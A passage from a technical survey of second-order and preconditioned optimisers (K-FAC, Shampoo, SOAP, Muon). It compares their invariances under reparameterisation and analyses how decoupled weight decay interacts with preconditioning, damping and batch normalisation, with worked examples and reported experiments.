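which is the old step converted to the new coordinates. Because of the constant 1 in a, the result also covers shifts of the inputs, and so the switch from the sigmoid to tanh. Martens and Grosse show that the undamped step without interactions between layers equals a plain gradient step in a transformed network, where each layer's inputs and output gradients have mean zero, unit variance and no correlations.

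K-FAC's invariance doesn't include all of the diagonal Fisher's. The diagonal Fisher compensates exactly for rescaling a single weight inside a matrix, but K-FAC's result doesn't cover this change because it is not of the form QWP⁻¹.

Damping, which Martens and Grosse regard as essential, reduces K-FAC's exact invariance from all invertible maps of a layer's inputs and outputs to rotations and reflections. *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers* (2016) points out that adding a multiple of the identity to A ⊗ B destroys the Kronecker form, so K-FAC adds multiples of the identity to A and B separately. Under an invertible map P, the sum A + γI transforms correctly only if PPᵀ = I, which means that P is a rotation or reflection.

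EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected form of K-FAC, keeps the eigenvectors of A ⊗ B and replaces its eigenvalues. *Towards Guided Descent* (Nagwekar, 2025) describes the result as the optimal diagonal in the Kronecker eigenbasis. EK-FAC rotates the gradient to U_BᵀMU_A, where the columns of U_A and U_B are the eigenvectors of A and B. It then divides each entry by the mean square of the corresponding single-example derivative and rotates back. In the one-weight example it would divide by the correct values, 41 and 9.

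EK-FAC is at least as close as K-FAC to the layer's true Fisher block in squared error, but it keeps fewer invariances. Its eigenvectors rotate with the inputs, but stretching the inputs unevenly changes the eigenvectors in a way that the new eigenvalues do not generally undo. A closer approximation to the Fisher matrix can therefore depend more on the choice of coordinates.

### Shampoo and SOAP

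Shampoo does without a layer's inputs and output gradients and uses only the gradient matrix M of each batch. It keeps running averages for the rows and columns,

L ← βL + (1 − β)MMᵀ and R ← βR + (1 − β)MᵀM,

and updates W ← W − ηL^(−1/4)MR^(−1/4). Many implementations use the exponent −1/2 instead. For a single example, M = gaᵀ, so MMᵀ = ‖a‖²ggᵀ and MᵀM = ‖g‖²aaᵀ. L is then a version of K-FAC's B that gives more weight to examples with large inputs, and R is a version of A that gives more weight to examples with large output gradients.

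Morwani, Shapira and colleagues (2024), in *A New Perspective on Shampoo's Preconditioner*, make the link to the Gauss-Newton matrix precise. Let H be the average outer product of the flattened gradient with itself. If each gradient comes from one example with a label drawn from the model, H is the layer's Fisher block, which equals its Gauss-Newton block for the usual classification loss. The Kronecker product closest to H in squared error can be found by repeating

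L ← E[MRMᵀ] and R ← E[MᵀLM].

If the iteration starts from identity matrices, the first round gives L = E[MMᵀ] and R = E[MᵀM], which are Shampoo's matrices. On several data sets and architectures, the resulting R ⊗ L was very close to the best Kronecker product, apart from an overall scale, though the fit was worse for some vision transformers.

The original derivation of Shampoo approximated H by R^(1/2) ⊗ L^(1/2), but Morwani and colleagues found that this fits much less well than R ⊗ L. With R ⊗ L as the approximation, a natural-gradient step would use L⁻¹MR⁻¹. Using the exponent −1/2 instead corresponds to dividing by the square root of H, as Adam does with the diagonal of H. *Towards Efficient Optimizer Design for LLM via Structured Fisher Approximation* (2025) likewise derives Shampoo by approximating the Fisher matrix and then taking a square-root natural-gradient step.

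Shampoo is invariant to rotations with any of these exponents. If P and Q are rotations, the gradient becomes QMPᵀ, L becomes QLQᵀ and R becomes PRPᵀ. Powers of L and R rotate in the same way, so the whole step rotates with the weights. An uneven stretch of the inputs also alters L, because MMᵀ sums over the columns of M as if they had the same units. With the exponent −1/2, Shampoo compensates when a whole weight matrix is multiplied by one constant. Implementations often lose this property through grafting, which here means giving the step the same length as Adam's.

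KL-Shampoo avoids part of the problem by fitting L and R differently. It chooses them to satisfy L = E[MR⁻¹Mᵀ] and R = E[MᵀL⁻¹M], which minimises a KL divergence between Gaussian distributions instead of a squared error. These matrices transform correctly under every invertible P and Q. But KL-Shampoo still takes square roots when it computes the step, so the step is invariant only under rotations. Unlike Shampoo with the exponent −1/2, KL-Shampoo does not even compensate for multiplying the whole weight matrix by a constant.

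SOAP runs Adam in the eigenvectors of Shampoo's matrices. If the columns of U_L and U_R are the eigenvectors of L and R, the update is

W ← W − ηU_L Adam(U_LᵀMU_R)U_Rᵀ.

SOAP has the same layout as EK-FAC, but uses training labels, batch gradients and Adam's square root. Its eigenvectors rotate along with the weights, which removes Adam's dependence on the choice of axes. On its first step, Adam moves roughly by the sign of each gradient entry, so a gradient of (3, 1) gives a step along (1, 1). Rotating the axes so that the gradient lies along the first one makes Adam step along the gradient itself. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) shows that if the input data rotate, the decision boundaries learned with Shampoo rotate with them, and extends the argument to SOAP. Like Adam, SOAP still cannot compensate for a change of scale, because of the square root.

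### Muon as Shampoo without accumulation

Muon stores no L or R. It keeps a running average M of the gradient, with singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values and U and V have perpendicular columns of length one. The update sets every singular value to one:

W ← W − ηUVᵀ.

In practice, a few matrix multiplications known as Newton-Schulz iterations approximate UVᵀ. As Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, point out, Shampoo gives the same step if it uses only the current gradient. Then L = MMᵀ = UΣ²Uᵀ and R = MᵀM = VΣ²Vᵀ, so

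L^(−1/4)MR^(−1/4) = (UΣ^(−1/2)Uᵀ)(UΣVᵀ)(VΣ^(−1/2)Vᵀ) = UVᵀ.

Shampoo without its averages reduces to Muon's update, UVᵀ, only if the exponent is −1/4. An exponent of −1/2 gives UΣ⁻¹Vᵀ, which takes the largest steps in the singular directions where the gradient is smallest. Adam without its averages reduces to mᵢ/√(mᵢ²), the sign of each gradient entry, so Muon is related to Shampoo as a sign-based method is to Adam. *ARO* (2026) writes both SOAP and Muon as rotating the gradient, applying a simple rule and rotating back. For Muon, rotating by Uᵀ gives ΣVᵀ, and the rule scales each row to length one.

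If P and Q are rotations, the gradient becomes QMPᵀ = (QU)Σ(PV)ᵀ, and Muon's step becomes Q(UVᵀ)Pᵀ, which is the old step in the new coordinates. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) makes the same observation and contrasts Muon with optimisers that average the square of each gradient entry.

Stretching one input breaks this agreement. Suppose the gradient M is a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1. Then UVᵀ is the identity, and Muon lowers both diagonal weights by η. If we double the first input and halve the weights that multiply it, the gradient's diagonal entries become 6 and 1, but UVᵀ is still the identity. In the original coordinates, Muon now lowers the first weight by 2η and the second by η. The two steps point in different directions, so changing the learning rate cannot make them equal.

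Veprikov and colleagues built a version of Muon that compensates for rescaling each weight. It divides every gradient entry by its root mean square, orthogonalises the result and divides by the root mean square again. Because the division works entry by entry, this version loses Muon's invariance to rotations.

### How far these are Fisher methods

K-FAC and the unitwise natural gradient approximate F directly and invert the approximation. Adam, Shampoo and SOAP instead use the training labels, average gradients over a batch before multiplying them together, and take a square root. Morwani and colleagues examined the first two differences for Shampoo. If the labels are sampled from the model, averaging first does no harm in expectation, because each example's expected gradient is zero. With training labels, the expected gradient is not zero, and its square enters the estimate.

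Suppose the single-example gradients of one parameter have mean 1 and variance 100, so their mean square is 101. The mean square of a batch gradient is 1 + 100/n for n examples. Multiplying by n to undo the averaging gives 101 for a batch of one and 356 for a batch of 256. In the larger batch, 256 of the 356 comes from the average gradient. In Morwani and colleagues' experiments, the fit to the Gauss-Newton matrix stayed good with training labels and single examples but worsened with batches of 256. Large-scale training uses large batches, so the Fisher description of Shampoo is weakest there.

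Eschenhagen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying Shampoo*, go further and argue that Shampoo should not be viewed as an approximation to the Fisher matrix, the Gauss-Newton matrix or full-matrix Adam, which would use the square root of H itself. If Shampoo worked by approximating full-matrix Adam, the exact version should do at least as well. To get the exact version, they flattened each weight matrix into a vector, except where the vector would have been too long. This version did worse than ordinary Shampoo in two image classifiers. In a language model with 320 million parameters, applying Shampoo only to the hidden weight matrices gave a perplexity of 25.26. Extending it to the embeddings and output layer raised this to 25.46, and extending it to vector parameters instead raised it to 25.64.

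Eschenhagen and colleagues describe Shampoo as Muon with averaging. Muon makes every step orthogonal, while an idealised KL-Shampoo makes its steps orthogonal on average over recent batches and weights. This description explains why the matrix shape matters, but they acknowledge that nobody yet knows why such steps suit neural networks.

Their experiment is stronger evidence against approximating full-matrix Adam than against approximating the Fisher matrix. Full-matrix Adam differs from the Fisher matrix in using training labels, batch gradients and a square root, and these differences may explain its poor results. Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) found in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* that training took far fewer steps when preconditioned with each layer's actual Gauss-Newton matrix than with SOAP. This suggests that the curvature is useful and that SOAP captures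 only part of it.

Eschenhagen and colleagues cite a rival explanation for K-FAC's success, Benzing's argument that K-FAC really approximates gradient descent on the neurons' outputs, which needs only the input factor A. They tested the corresponding idea on KL-Shampoo. Perplexity was 25.42 with only R, the counterpart of A, 26.08 with only L, and 24.95 with both. The input side therefore seems to matter more, but it does not account for the whole benefit.

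Muon has little connection to the Fisher matrix beyond its algebraic relation to Shampoo. UVᵀ is the steepest step among steps whose largest singular value is at most one, and this constraint limits the size of the weight change rather than its effect on the predictions.

The table below compares the methods under linear changes of coordinates, assuming no damping or grafting and equivalent starting weights. "Rotations" include reflections and apply separately to a layer's inputs and outputs.

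| Method | Structure | Invariance kept | Invariance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal Fisher | One number per parameter | Rescaling each parameter separately | Any mixing of parameters |
| Adam | One number per parameter, with a square root | Sign changes and reordering | Rescaling and mixing |
| Unitwise natural gradient | One full block per unit | Any invertible linear map of a unit's incoming weights and bias | Mixing the weights of different units |
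| Quasi-diagonal | Diagonal plus bias-weight terms | Shifting and rescaling each incoming signal | Mixing incoming signals |
| K-FAC | Kronecker product of input and output-gradient matrices | Invertible linear maps of a layer's inputs and outputs, and shifts of its inputs | Rescaling a single weight in a matrix |
| EK-FAC | K-FAC's eigenvectors with corrected eigenvalues | Rotations and a common rescaling | Uneven stretches |
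| Shampoo, exponent −1/4 | Row and column averages of batch gradients | Rotations | Any rescaling |
| Shampoo, exponent −1/2 | The same averages | Rotations and a common rescaling | Uneven stretches |
| SOAP | Adam in Shampoo's eigenvectors | Rotations | Any rescaling |
| Muon | Singular vectors of the averaged gradient | Rotations | Any rescaling |

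## Weight decay inside a preconditioned optimiser

That table covers only steps taken on the loss alone. Weight decay adds a second term to each step, and an optimiser keeps or loses its invariance depending on whether the preconditioner multiplies that term.

### Two updates and the penalties they imply

Taking C⁻¹ out as a common factor makes the two forms of decay easy to compare:

| | Update | Training settles where |
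|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty | θ ← θ − ηC⁻¹(∇L + λθ) | ∇L = −λθ |
| Decoupled decay | θ ← θ − ηC⁻¹(∇L + λCθ) | ∇L = −λCθ |

Multiplying out the second update recovers (1 − ηλ)θ − ηC⁻¹∇L. The preconditioner remains in the condition for a stationary point under decoupled decay, but cancels out under an L2 penalty, where it affects only the path the weights take. If C is constant, λCθ is the gradient of (λ/2)θᵀCθ, so decoupled decay acts like a penalty on the squared length of θ in the metric defined by C. Loshchilov and Hutter proved this for a fixed diagonal C. Weights with large entries in C, which in practice have had large gradients, shrink more than they would under an L2 penalty.

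Real preconditioners change during training, so decoupled weight decay only approximately matches the penalty (λ/2)θᵀCθ. Grosse (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods, Normalization, and Weight Decay*, points out that the derivation treats C as fixed, whereas K-FAC's matrix depends on the weights. The penalty's gradient then has a further term, from the change in C, which decoupled decay leaves out. Adam and K-FAC also compute C from running averages over past batches, so C is not a function of the current weights.

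The missing term can be large. For a coin with log-odds z, the Fisher matrix is F = p(1 − p). At p = 0.9, decoupled decay adds λFz = 0.198λ to the slope, whereas the slope of (λ/2)Fz² is 0.024λ. At p = 0.95, the two have opposite signs, 0.140λ and −0.045λ. F shrinks so quickly as the coin becomes more biased that Fz² starts to fall, so minimising it would push the coin towards certainty, whereas decoupled decay always pulls z towards zero. Fz is exactly the slope of p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), the negative entropy, which is lowest for a fair coin.

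### A regression with one weak direction

Take a linear regression with two weights, target noise of variance 1, and uncorrelated inputs with mean squares 1 and 0.01. The loss has curvatures 1 and 0.01, which are also the diagonal entries of the Fisher matrix. Suppose training without a penalty settles at (1, 1), and let λ = 0.1. With weight decay, a weight with curvature a and preconditioner entry c settles where a(θ − 1) + λcθ = 0, so θ = a/(a + λc). With an L2 penalty, the same formula holds with c = 1, whatever the preconditioner.

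| Update | θ₁ | θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty, any preconditioner | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| Decoupled decay, C = F | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| Decoupled decay, C = F + 0.01I | 0.908 | 0.833 |
| Decoupled decay, C = F^(1/2) | 0.909 | 0.500 |

The L2 penalty removes 91% of the second weight, θ₂, because the data barely constrain it. Decoupled decay with the exact natural gradient shrinks both weights by the same factor, 1/(1 + λ), because the implied penalty is weak where the curvature is low. It therefore does not selectively suppress poorly determined directions. With 100 examples, the noise gives the unpenalised estimate of θ₂ a standard deviation of 1. The L2 penalty reduces this to 0.09, and decoupled decay reduces it to 0.91. The L2 penalty also removes most of any real effect of θ₂, so the suppression helps only if the true value of θ₂ is small.

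Damping restores some of the suppression, because with C = F + δI the implied penalty is (λ/2)θᵀFθ + (λδ/2)‖θ‖², which includes an L2 penalty of strength λδ, here 0.001. The last row of the table shows an idealised AdamW, whose preconditioner is the square root of the Fisher diagonal. It lies between the L2 penalty and the natural gradient.

### Which version is coordinate-free

Let ψ = Aθ for an invertible matrix A. The gradient becomes A⁻ᵀ∇L and the inverse Fisher matrix becomes AF⁻¹Aᵀ. Decoupled decay applied to ψ gives

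(1 − ηλ)Aθ − η(AF⁻¹Aᵀ)(A⁻ᵀ∇L) = A[(1 − ηλ)θ − ηF⁻¹∇L],

which is the old step converted to the new coordinates. Finite steps agree exactly. An L2 penalty reapplied in the new coordinates, as (λ/2)‖ψ‖², gives

A[θ − ηF⁻¹(∇L + λAᵀAθ)].

This matches the old step for every θ only if AᵀA = I, which means that A is a rotation or reflection.

Substituting ψ₂ = 0.1θ₂ in the regression makes both curvatures 1. An L2 penalty on the new coordinates then gives θ₂ = 0.909 instead of 0.091, while decoupled decay gives 0.909 in both the old and new coordinates. The two methods have the same update in the new coordinates because F is the identity there, so decoupled decay with a constant Fisher matrix is equivalent to an L2 penalty in coordinates chosen to make F = I.

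Neither kind of weight decay is invariant to translations of the parameters, because both pull the parameters towards zero and a translation changes which function zero represents. Without decay, even plain gradient descent follows the same path after a translation, according to *Unnatural Algorithms in Machine Learning* (2023). *A Coordinate-Free Construction of Scalable Natural Gradient* (2018) shows that K-FAC's step is exactly invariant to affine changes of a layer's inputs and outputs. With decoupled decay, this invariance holds only for changes that keep zero weights and biases at zero. Switching from sigmoid to tanh is one such change, because each new bias is a combination of the old bias and the old weights with no constant added.

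Nonlinear maps also break both versions. In continuous time, decoupled decay moves θ at velocity −λθ, which a map φ with Jacobian J converts to −λJθ. Decay applied directly to ψ has velocity −λφ(θ). These agree everywhere only if φ(θ) = J(θ)θ, and the only smooth maps around the origin with that property are linear. The coin that landed heads 9 times in 10 shows both failures, again with λ = 0.1:

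| Coordinate | p with an L2 penalty | p with natural gradient and decoupled decay |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.776 | 0.879 |
| Probability of heads | 0.891 | 0.818 |
| Probability of tails | 0.901 | 0.909 |

The last two coordinates differ only in direction and origin, yet decoupled decay gives 0.818 in one and 0.909 in the other.

AdamW is not invariant even to a simple rescaling. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, proves that multiplying a weight by s preserves AdamW's path only if one also multiplies that weight's learning rate η by s and divides its ε and decay coefficient λ by s. The gradient step requires the change in η, and the change in λ only offsets it, keeping the product ηλ and therefore the decay factor the same.

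Imbalance between paired weight matrices can harm later training. Kim trained a language model with 123.8 million parameters for 10,000 steps, then scaled up one matrix in each pair whose scales offset each other, such as queries and keys, and scaled down the other, by a factor that grew with depth. The edit changed the validation loss by less than 0.0001, but after 5,000 more steps with a fresh AdamW state, perplexity was 24.62, against 20.84 without the edit. Equalising the norms within each pair at the restart and every 50 steps brought perplexity down to 20.85. Weight decay alone did not restore the balance. Kim also found that query and key norms in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model drifted apart during pretraining, by a factor of up to about six in deep layers, so the near-balance that Kobayashi and colleagues measured in Llama 2 is not universal.

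### Does geometry make decoupled decay the natural choice?

Harvey (2025), in *The Optimiser Hidden in Plain Sight*, describes optimisers that use the metric of the loss surface, in which the length of a step includes the change in the loss as well as the change in the weights. Harvey adds weight decay as a separate term, −λθ, outside the inverse metric, and argues for this placement on the basis of general covariance, the requirement that an equation keep its form in every coordinate system.

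The gradient term meets that requirement because any smooth change of coordinates turns G⁻¹∇L into JG⁻¹∇L, which is how a velocity transforms. The decay term meets it only for linear changes. A list of coordinates behaves like a vector only after an origin and the straight lines through it have been chosen, and a metric does not include an origin. Harvey's claim therefore holds for linear changes of coordinates but not in general, as the coin example shows.

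Even under a linear change of parameters, the optimiser follows the same path only if the metric transforms by its rule. Harvey builds the metric from a base matrix, either the identity or the diagonal matrix of RMSprop, a forerunner of Adam. Using the identity again after stretching the parameters amounts to choosing a different metric, so the identity version follows the same path only under rotations and reflections.

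In a footnote, Harvey suggests adding λθᵀGθ to the loss instead, and states that this makes coupled and decoupled decay equivalent. This is true for a constant G, apart from a factor of two in λ. But Harvey's G contains ∇L∇Lᵀ, so the gradient of the penalty also includes second derivatives of the loss, which decoupled decay omits. The value of θᵀGθ also changes under nonlinear reparameterisation. The squared distance between the network's function and a chosen reference function would not change, but using it requires choosing the reference function.

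Loshchilov and Hutter give a different justification, which they credit to Laurence Aitchison. In Aitchison's theory, an optimiser estimates the best value of each weight, which drifts as the other weights change. The preconditioner is the uncertainty of this estimate. It scales the evidence from each batch but not the assumed drift towards zero, so the decay is decoupled. The argument shows that decoupled decay fits a coherent model of learning, but it is weaker as a reason to use decoupled decay, because the theory assumes the drift that produces it.

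### Decay in Adam and Muon

Decoupled decay can't be read as a quadratic penalty when C shrinks along with the gradient. Without its running averages, Adam has C = |g| for a weight θ with gradient g, so training settles where g = −λ|g|θ. This requires either g = 0 or |θ| = 1/λ, the limit on AdamW's weights described earlier.

*Cautious Weight Decay* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives limits of this kind for two optimisers. With Lion, which uses only the sign of each update entry, no weight can exceed 1/λ in absolute value, and with Muon the same limit applies to the singular values of each weight matrix. In the regression the limit is 10, so AdamW without gradient noise would settle at (1, 1). The idealised AdamW in the table settles at (0.909, 0.5) because noise keeps its preconditioner from vanishing.

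Chen and colleagues propose decaying a weight only when the optimiser's own step moves it towards zero. Training then settles only where the gradient of the original loss is zero. They report lower final losses for AdamW, Lion and Muon in language models with 338 million to 2 billion parameters.

An L2 penalty has a different problem in Adam, because the running averages mix the penalty's gradient with the data's gradient. Where the data's gradient is much smaller than λθ, Adam divides λθ by its own recent size and moves the weight towards zero by about η per step, whatever λ is. In *Understanding Decoupled and Early Weight Decay*, Bjorck, Weinberger and Gomes (2020) identify this mixing, rather than adaptive step sizes as such, as the main problem that decoupling solves. In language and reinforcement-learning tasks, they found that decoupling made tuning easier but did not improve final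 performance over a well-tuned L2 penalty. Loshchilov and Hutter had reported a 15% relative improvement in test error on image classification, so AdamW's advantage in final accuracy may depend on the task.

### Weight decay and K-FAC on image classifiers

The main experiments on decay with K-FAC date from 2018 and use networks that are small by current standards. Zhang and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, VGG16 and a widened ResNet32, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They compared SGD, Adam and two versions of K-FAC. One approximates the Fisher matrix, using labels sampled from the model. The other approximates the classical Gauss-Newton matrix E[JᵀJ], where J holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. This matrix measures a step by the squared change in the logits. They chose the learning rate and decay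 strength for each method by grid search on 5,000 held-out images.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent, without and then with decoupled decay. The last four rows use batch normalisation and data augmentation (random flips and crops).

| Network and data | SGD | Adam | K-FAC, Gauss-Newton | K-FAC, Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10, neither | 83.20 → 84.87 | 83.16 → 84.12 | 83.85 → 89.81 | 85.58 → 89.60 |
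| ResNet32, CIFAR-10, neither | 85.47 → 86.63 | 84.43 → 87.54 | 85.24 → 90.64 | 86.82 → 90.22 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 91.71 → 93.39 | 92.89 → 93.62 | 93.19 → 93.80 | 93.12 → 93.90 |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-10 | 92.95 → 95.14 | 93.63 → 94.66 | 93.44 → 95.04 | 93.80 → 95.35 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 68.42 → 73.31 | 69.88 → 74.22 | 67.46 → 73.57 | 71.05 → 73.36 |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-100 | 73.61 → 77.73 | 73.60 → 77.40 | 73.70 → 78.02 | 74.49 → 78.01 |

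Decay helped in every case, and decoupled decay beat the L2 penalty wherever the two differ. Without batch normalisation, decay raised accuracy by 3.4 to 6.0 points for K-FAC and only 1.2 to 1.7 for SGD. It also prevented most of the accuracy loss from large batches. For ResNet32 on CIFAR-100 with Gauss-Newton K-FAC, raising the batch size from 128 to 2,000 lowered accuracy by 8.3 points without decay and 1.1 with it. The drops for SGD were almost the same, at 8.2 and 0.9 points.

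Goldfarb, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Convex Self-Concordant Functions*, repeated the four K-FAC runs that used decay, batch normalisation and augmentation, with ten random seeds each. They obtained 93.88, 95.24, 73.53 and 78.08, all within 0.2 points of the Fisher column. The standard deviations range from 0.13 to 0.47, so the benefit of decay is much larger than the variation between seeds, but some differences between optimisers with decay are not. They did not repeat the runs without decay or test why decay helps.

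Zhang and colleagues concluded that no single explanation covers all these gains, and proposed three, each for a different combination of optimiser and architecture.

### With batch normalisation, decay keeps steps large

Doubling the weights that feed batch normalisation halves their gradient. A gradient step is then half as long and the weight vector twice as long, so the step turns the vector only a quarter as far. Only the vector's direction affects the network's output, so the effective learning rate is proportional to η/‖θ‖². Without decay, the norm in the first layer of ResNet32 grew enough to cut this rate tenfold in 50 epochs of SGD. With decay, the rate stayed roughly constant between scheduled reductions.

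Zhang and colleagues tested the explanation in two ways, first with a layer-by-layer ablation using SGD and Adam on CIFAR-100. Batch normalisation followed every layer except the last, so decay could restrict the functions available to the network only in the last layer. Most of the benefit came from decay on the convolutional layers, and decay on the last layer made no visible difference.

In the norm-matching test, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet32 without decay but, after every epoch, rescaled each normalised layer to its norm at the same epoch of a run with decay. The rescaling does not change the network's predictions. It closed almost the whole gap in test accuracy between training with and without decay, and adding decay to the last layer closed the rest. This is strong evidence that decay helps the normalised layers through the size of their weights over time, rather than by favouring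 simpler functions. They suggest that larger steps help because they increase gradient noise, which acts as a regulariser, but norm matching doesn't test this explanation.

Other groups have reproduced the result. Bjorck and colleagues matched norms in ResNet18, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 and roughly recovered the accuracy of several decay schedules, including decay only during the early epochs. *Initialization and Regularization of Factorized Neural Layers* reports supporting evidence from a low-rank ResNet-20. *FixNorm* (2021) fully recovered the effect of decay by holding the overall norm of the normalised convolutional layers constant.

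### Without normalisation, K-FAC with decay shrinks outputs

The explanation for K-FAC's larger gains starts from a property of ReLU networks without biases. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. If θₖ holds the weights of layer k and Jₖ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to them, it follows that

Jₖθₖ = f(x).

Suppose the preconditioner consists of one Gauss-Newton block per layer, Gₖ = E[JₖᵀJₖ]. The decay term for layer k is then

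λGₖθₖ = λE[JₖᵀJₖθₖ] = λE[Jₖᵀf],

which is the gradient of (λ/2)E‖f‖². Decoupled decay is therefore a penalty on the mean squared output, and the match is exact even though Gₖ changes with the weights. With the full Gauss-Newton matrix of a network with m weight matrices, the sum over layers gives Jθ = mf and a penalty m times as strong. Zhang and colleagues state the corresponding results for the quadratic form, θᵀGθ = m²E‖f‖² for the full matrix and mE‖f‖² for K-FAC. The K-FAC result requires a linear network, in which the Kronecker product reproduces each block exactly.

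The link to the input-output Jacobian Jₓ, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, takes one more step. Scaling the input also scales the output, so f(x) = Jₓx. In a linear network, Jₓ is the same for every input. If the inputs have mean zero, variance one and no correlations, then E[xxᵀ] = I and

E‖f‖² = E‖Jₓx‖² = tr(JₓᵀJₓE[xxᵀ]) = ‖Jₓ‖².

Decay with K-FAC then penalises the squared sensitivity of the outputs to the inputs.

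An L2 penalty on the factors of a product w = uv acts as a lasso penalty on w. Decoupled weight decay acts as a ridge penalty on w instead if the optimiser preconditions each factor by its undamped Gauss-Newton value, so it no longer pulls towards sparse or low-rank products. With damping δ and decay coefficient λ, a weak pull of strength λδ remains.

For a softmax classifier with exact Fisher blocks, the same steps give the entropy penalty found for the coin. Weight decay then adds a penalty of λ times the negative entropy of the predictions, averaged over the inputs, which discourages confident predictions. The Fisher-Rao norm, θᵀFθ, is only a rough guide to this penalty, because it becomes small again when the predictions are nearly certain.

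Zhang and colleagues checked whether the Jacobian result carries over to nonlinear networks by measuring ‖Jₓ‖² at the end of training:

| Optimiser | VGG16, no decay | VGG16, decay | ResNet32, no decay | ResNet32, decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 564 | 142 | 2,765 | 1,074 |
| K-FAC, Gauss-Newton | 498 | 51 | 2,115 | 64 |

Weight decay reduced the Jacobian norm by factors of 4 and 2.6 with SGD, and by factors of about 10 and 33 with K-FAC. Among networks that fitted their training data perfectly, a smaller Jacobian norm was correlated with a smaller gap between training and test loss.

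The measurements support the claim that K-FAC with decay reduces the Jacobian, but they are weaker evidence that this is why accuracy improves. Larger logits increase the loss on every confident mistake, so the test loss can rise even if the predicted classes stay the same. Multiplying all the weights of a bias-free ReLU network by 0.9 shrinks its outputs without changing any predicted class. So if the output penalty improves accuracy, it must do so by changing which function training finds, for instance by keeping the loss from flattening out once the network fits the training examples.

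Later evidence is mixed. D'Angelo and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with SGD and found that, as the product ηλ rose, the Jacobian norm fell steadily while the test error first fell and then rose. Decay can therefore shrink the Jacobian without K-FAC, and the smallest Jacobian did not give the best classifier. *Exact, Tractable Gauss-Newton Optimization in Deep Reversible Architectures Reveal Poor Generalization* (2024) reports that weight decay had a minimal effect on exact Gauss-Newton training on CIFAR-10, but the decay was an L2 penalty in the loss, so the result does not contradict an explanation that applies to decoupled decay.

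### With damping, decay preserves the curvature information

Under ideal, undamped K-FAC, neither the Jacobian nor the effective learning rate can explain a benefit from weight decay on batch-normalised layers. Rescaling these layers leaves the Jacobian unchanged, and K-FAC compensates for the rescaling, so the effective learning rate also stays the same. Yet in the layer-by-layer ablation with K-FAC on CIFAR-100, decay on the normalised layers gave a clear benefit, especially in the Fisher version. Decay on the last layer, which has no normalisation, had the largest effect, as the Jacobian explanation predicts.

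Zhang and colleagues trace the benefit in normalised layers to damping. Let θ̂ = θ/‖θ‖ be the direction of a layer's weights. Doubling the weights halves the gradients and so quarters the curvature matrix, which means that C(θ) = C(θ̂)/‖θ‖². With damping δ, the direction moves according to

θ̂ ← θ̂ − η(I − θ̂θ̂ᵀ)(C(θ̂) + ‖θ‖²δI)⁻¹∇L(θ̂),

up to terms of order η². The factor I − θ̂θ̂ᵀ removes any change in length. The effective damping is ‖θ‖²δ, so it grows with the weights. With their setting δ = 0.001, it is 0.001 for a layer of norm 1 and 0.9 for a layer of norm 30. If a curvature entry is 1, the larger layer's step in that direction is only about half the undamped one, and where curvature is much smaller, K-FAC behaves like gradient descent. Decay keeps the norm small and so preserves the second-order step.

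The Fisher version needs this more because its matrix shrinks during training. In the first layer of ResNet32, the trace of the Fisher matrix, computed for weights of norm 1, fell by four orders of magnitude in 50 epochs, while the trace of the Gauss-Newton matrix only doubled. The Fisher matrix contains the factor diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p lists the predicted class probabilities, and this factor approaches zero as the network assigns probabilities close to 1 to the training labels. A fixed δ then dominates even if the weights do not grow.

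The algebra is sound and the ablation fits it, but the evidence is less direct than the norm-matching evidence for SGD. Training without decay while lowering δ in proportion to 1/‖θ‖² would keep the effective damping constant and show how much of the benefit returns. Later work has mostly studied other questions. For example, *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) lists all three explanations but does not examine the two that concern K-FAC, because it studies only SGD and Adam.

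## Weight decay as control of weight size and step size

In batch-normalised layers, Zhang and colleagues closed almost the whole gap between training with and without decay by resetting the weights to the sizes they had in a run with decay. A short calculation gives those sizes and how fast the weights change direction once they reach them. For optimisers whose steps have a fixed maximum size, such as Lion and Muon, a second calculation shows that decay confines the weights to a ball. Decay does not act as a penalty on the function in either case.

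### The steady state of a scale-invariant layer

A layer with weights w is scale-invariant if L(cw) = L(w) for every c > 0. Differentiating this with respect to c at c = 1, and then with respect to w, gives

wᵀ∇L(w) = 0 and ∇L(cw) = ∇L(w)/c.

The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the weights and shrinks as they grow. Van Laarhoven (2017) pointed out in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* that λ does not affect which function minimises the L2-penalised loss, because the weights can shrink without changing the layer's output.

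Let r be the length of w, and let g be the length the gradient would have if w kept its direction but had length 1. The actual gradient then has length g/r. An SGD step with decay adds two perpendicular vectors, (1 − ηλ)w and −η∇L, so by Pythagoras

new r² = (1 − ηλ)²r² + η²g²/r².

Decay removes more length when r is large, and the gradient adds more when r is small, so the norm moves towards a balance. Setting the new r equal to the old one and dropping the tiny term in (ηλ)² gives

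r² = g√(η/(2λ)).

With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the squared norm settles at 10g.

The same right-angled triangle gives the angle the weight vector turns through in each step. After decay, the part of the vector along the old direction has length (1 − ηλ)r, and the whole vector again has length r. The cosine of the angle is therefore 1 − ηλ, so the angle is about √(2ηλ), or 0.01 radians for these settings. It does not depend on the gradient's size, so multiplying the loss by 100 makes the weights ten times longer but leaves the angle the same.

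The fourth power of r approaches its steady value as e^(−4ηλt), which takes about 5,000 steps here. Without decay there is no steady state. If g stays constant and the initial norm is small, r² grows as ηg√(2t) and the turn per step shrinks as 1/√(2t). It is 0.01 radians after 5,000 steps and 0.001 after 500,000, whatever the learning rate.

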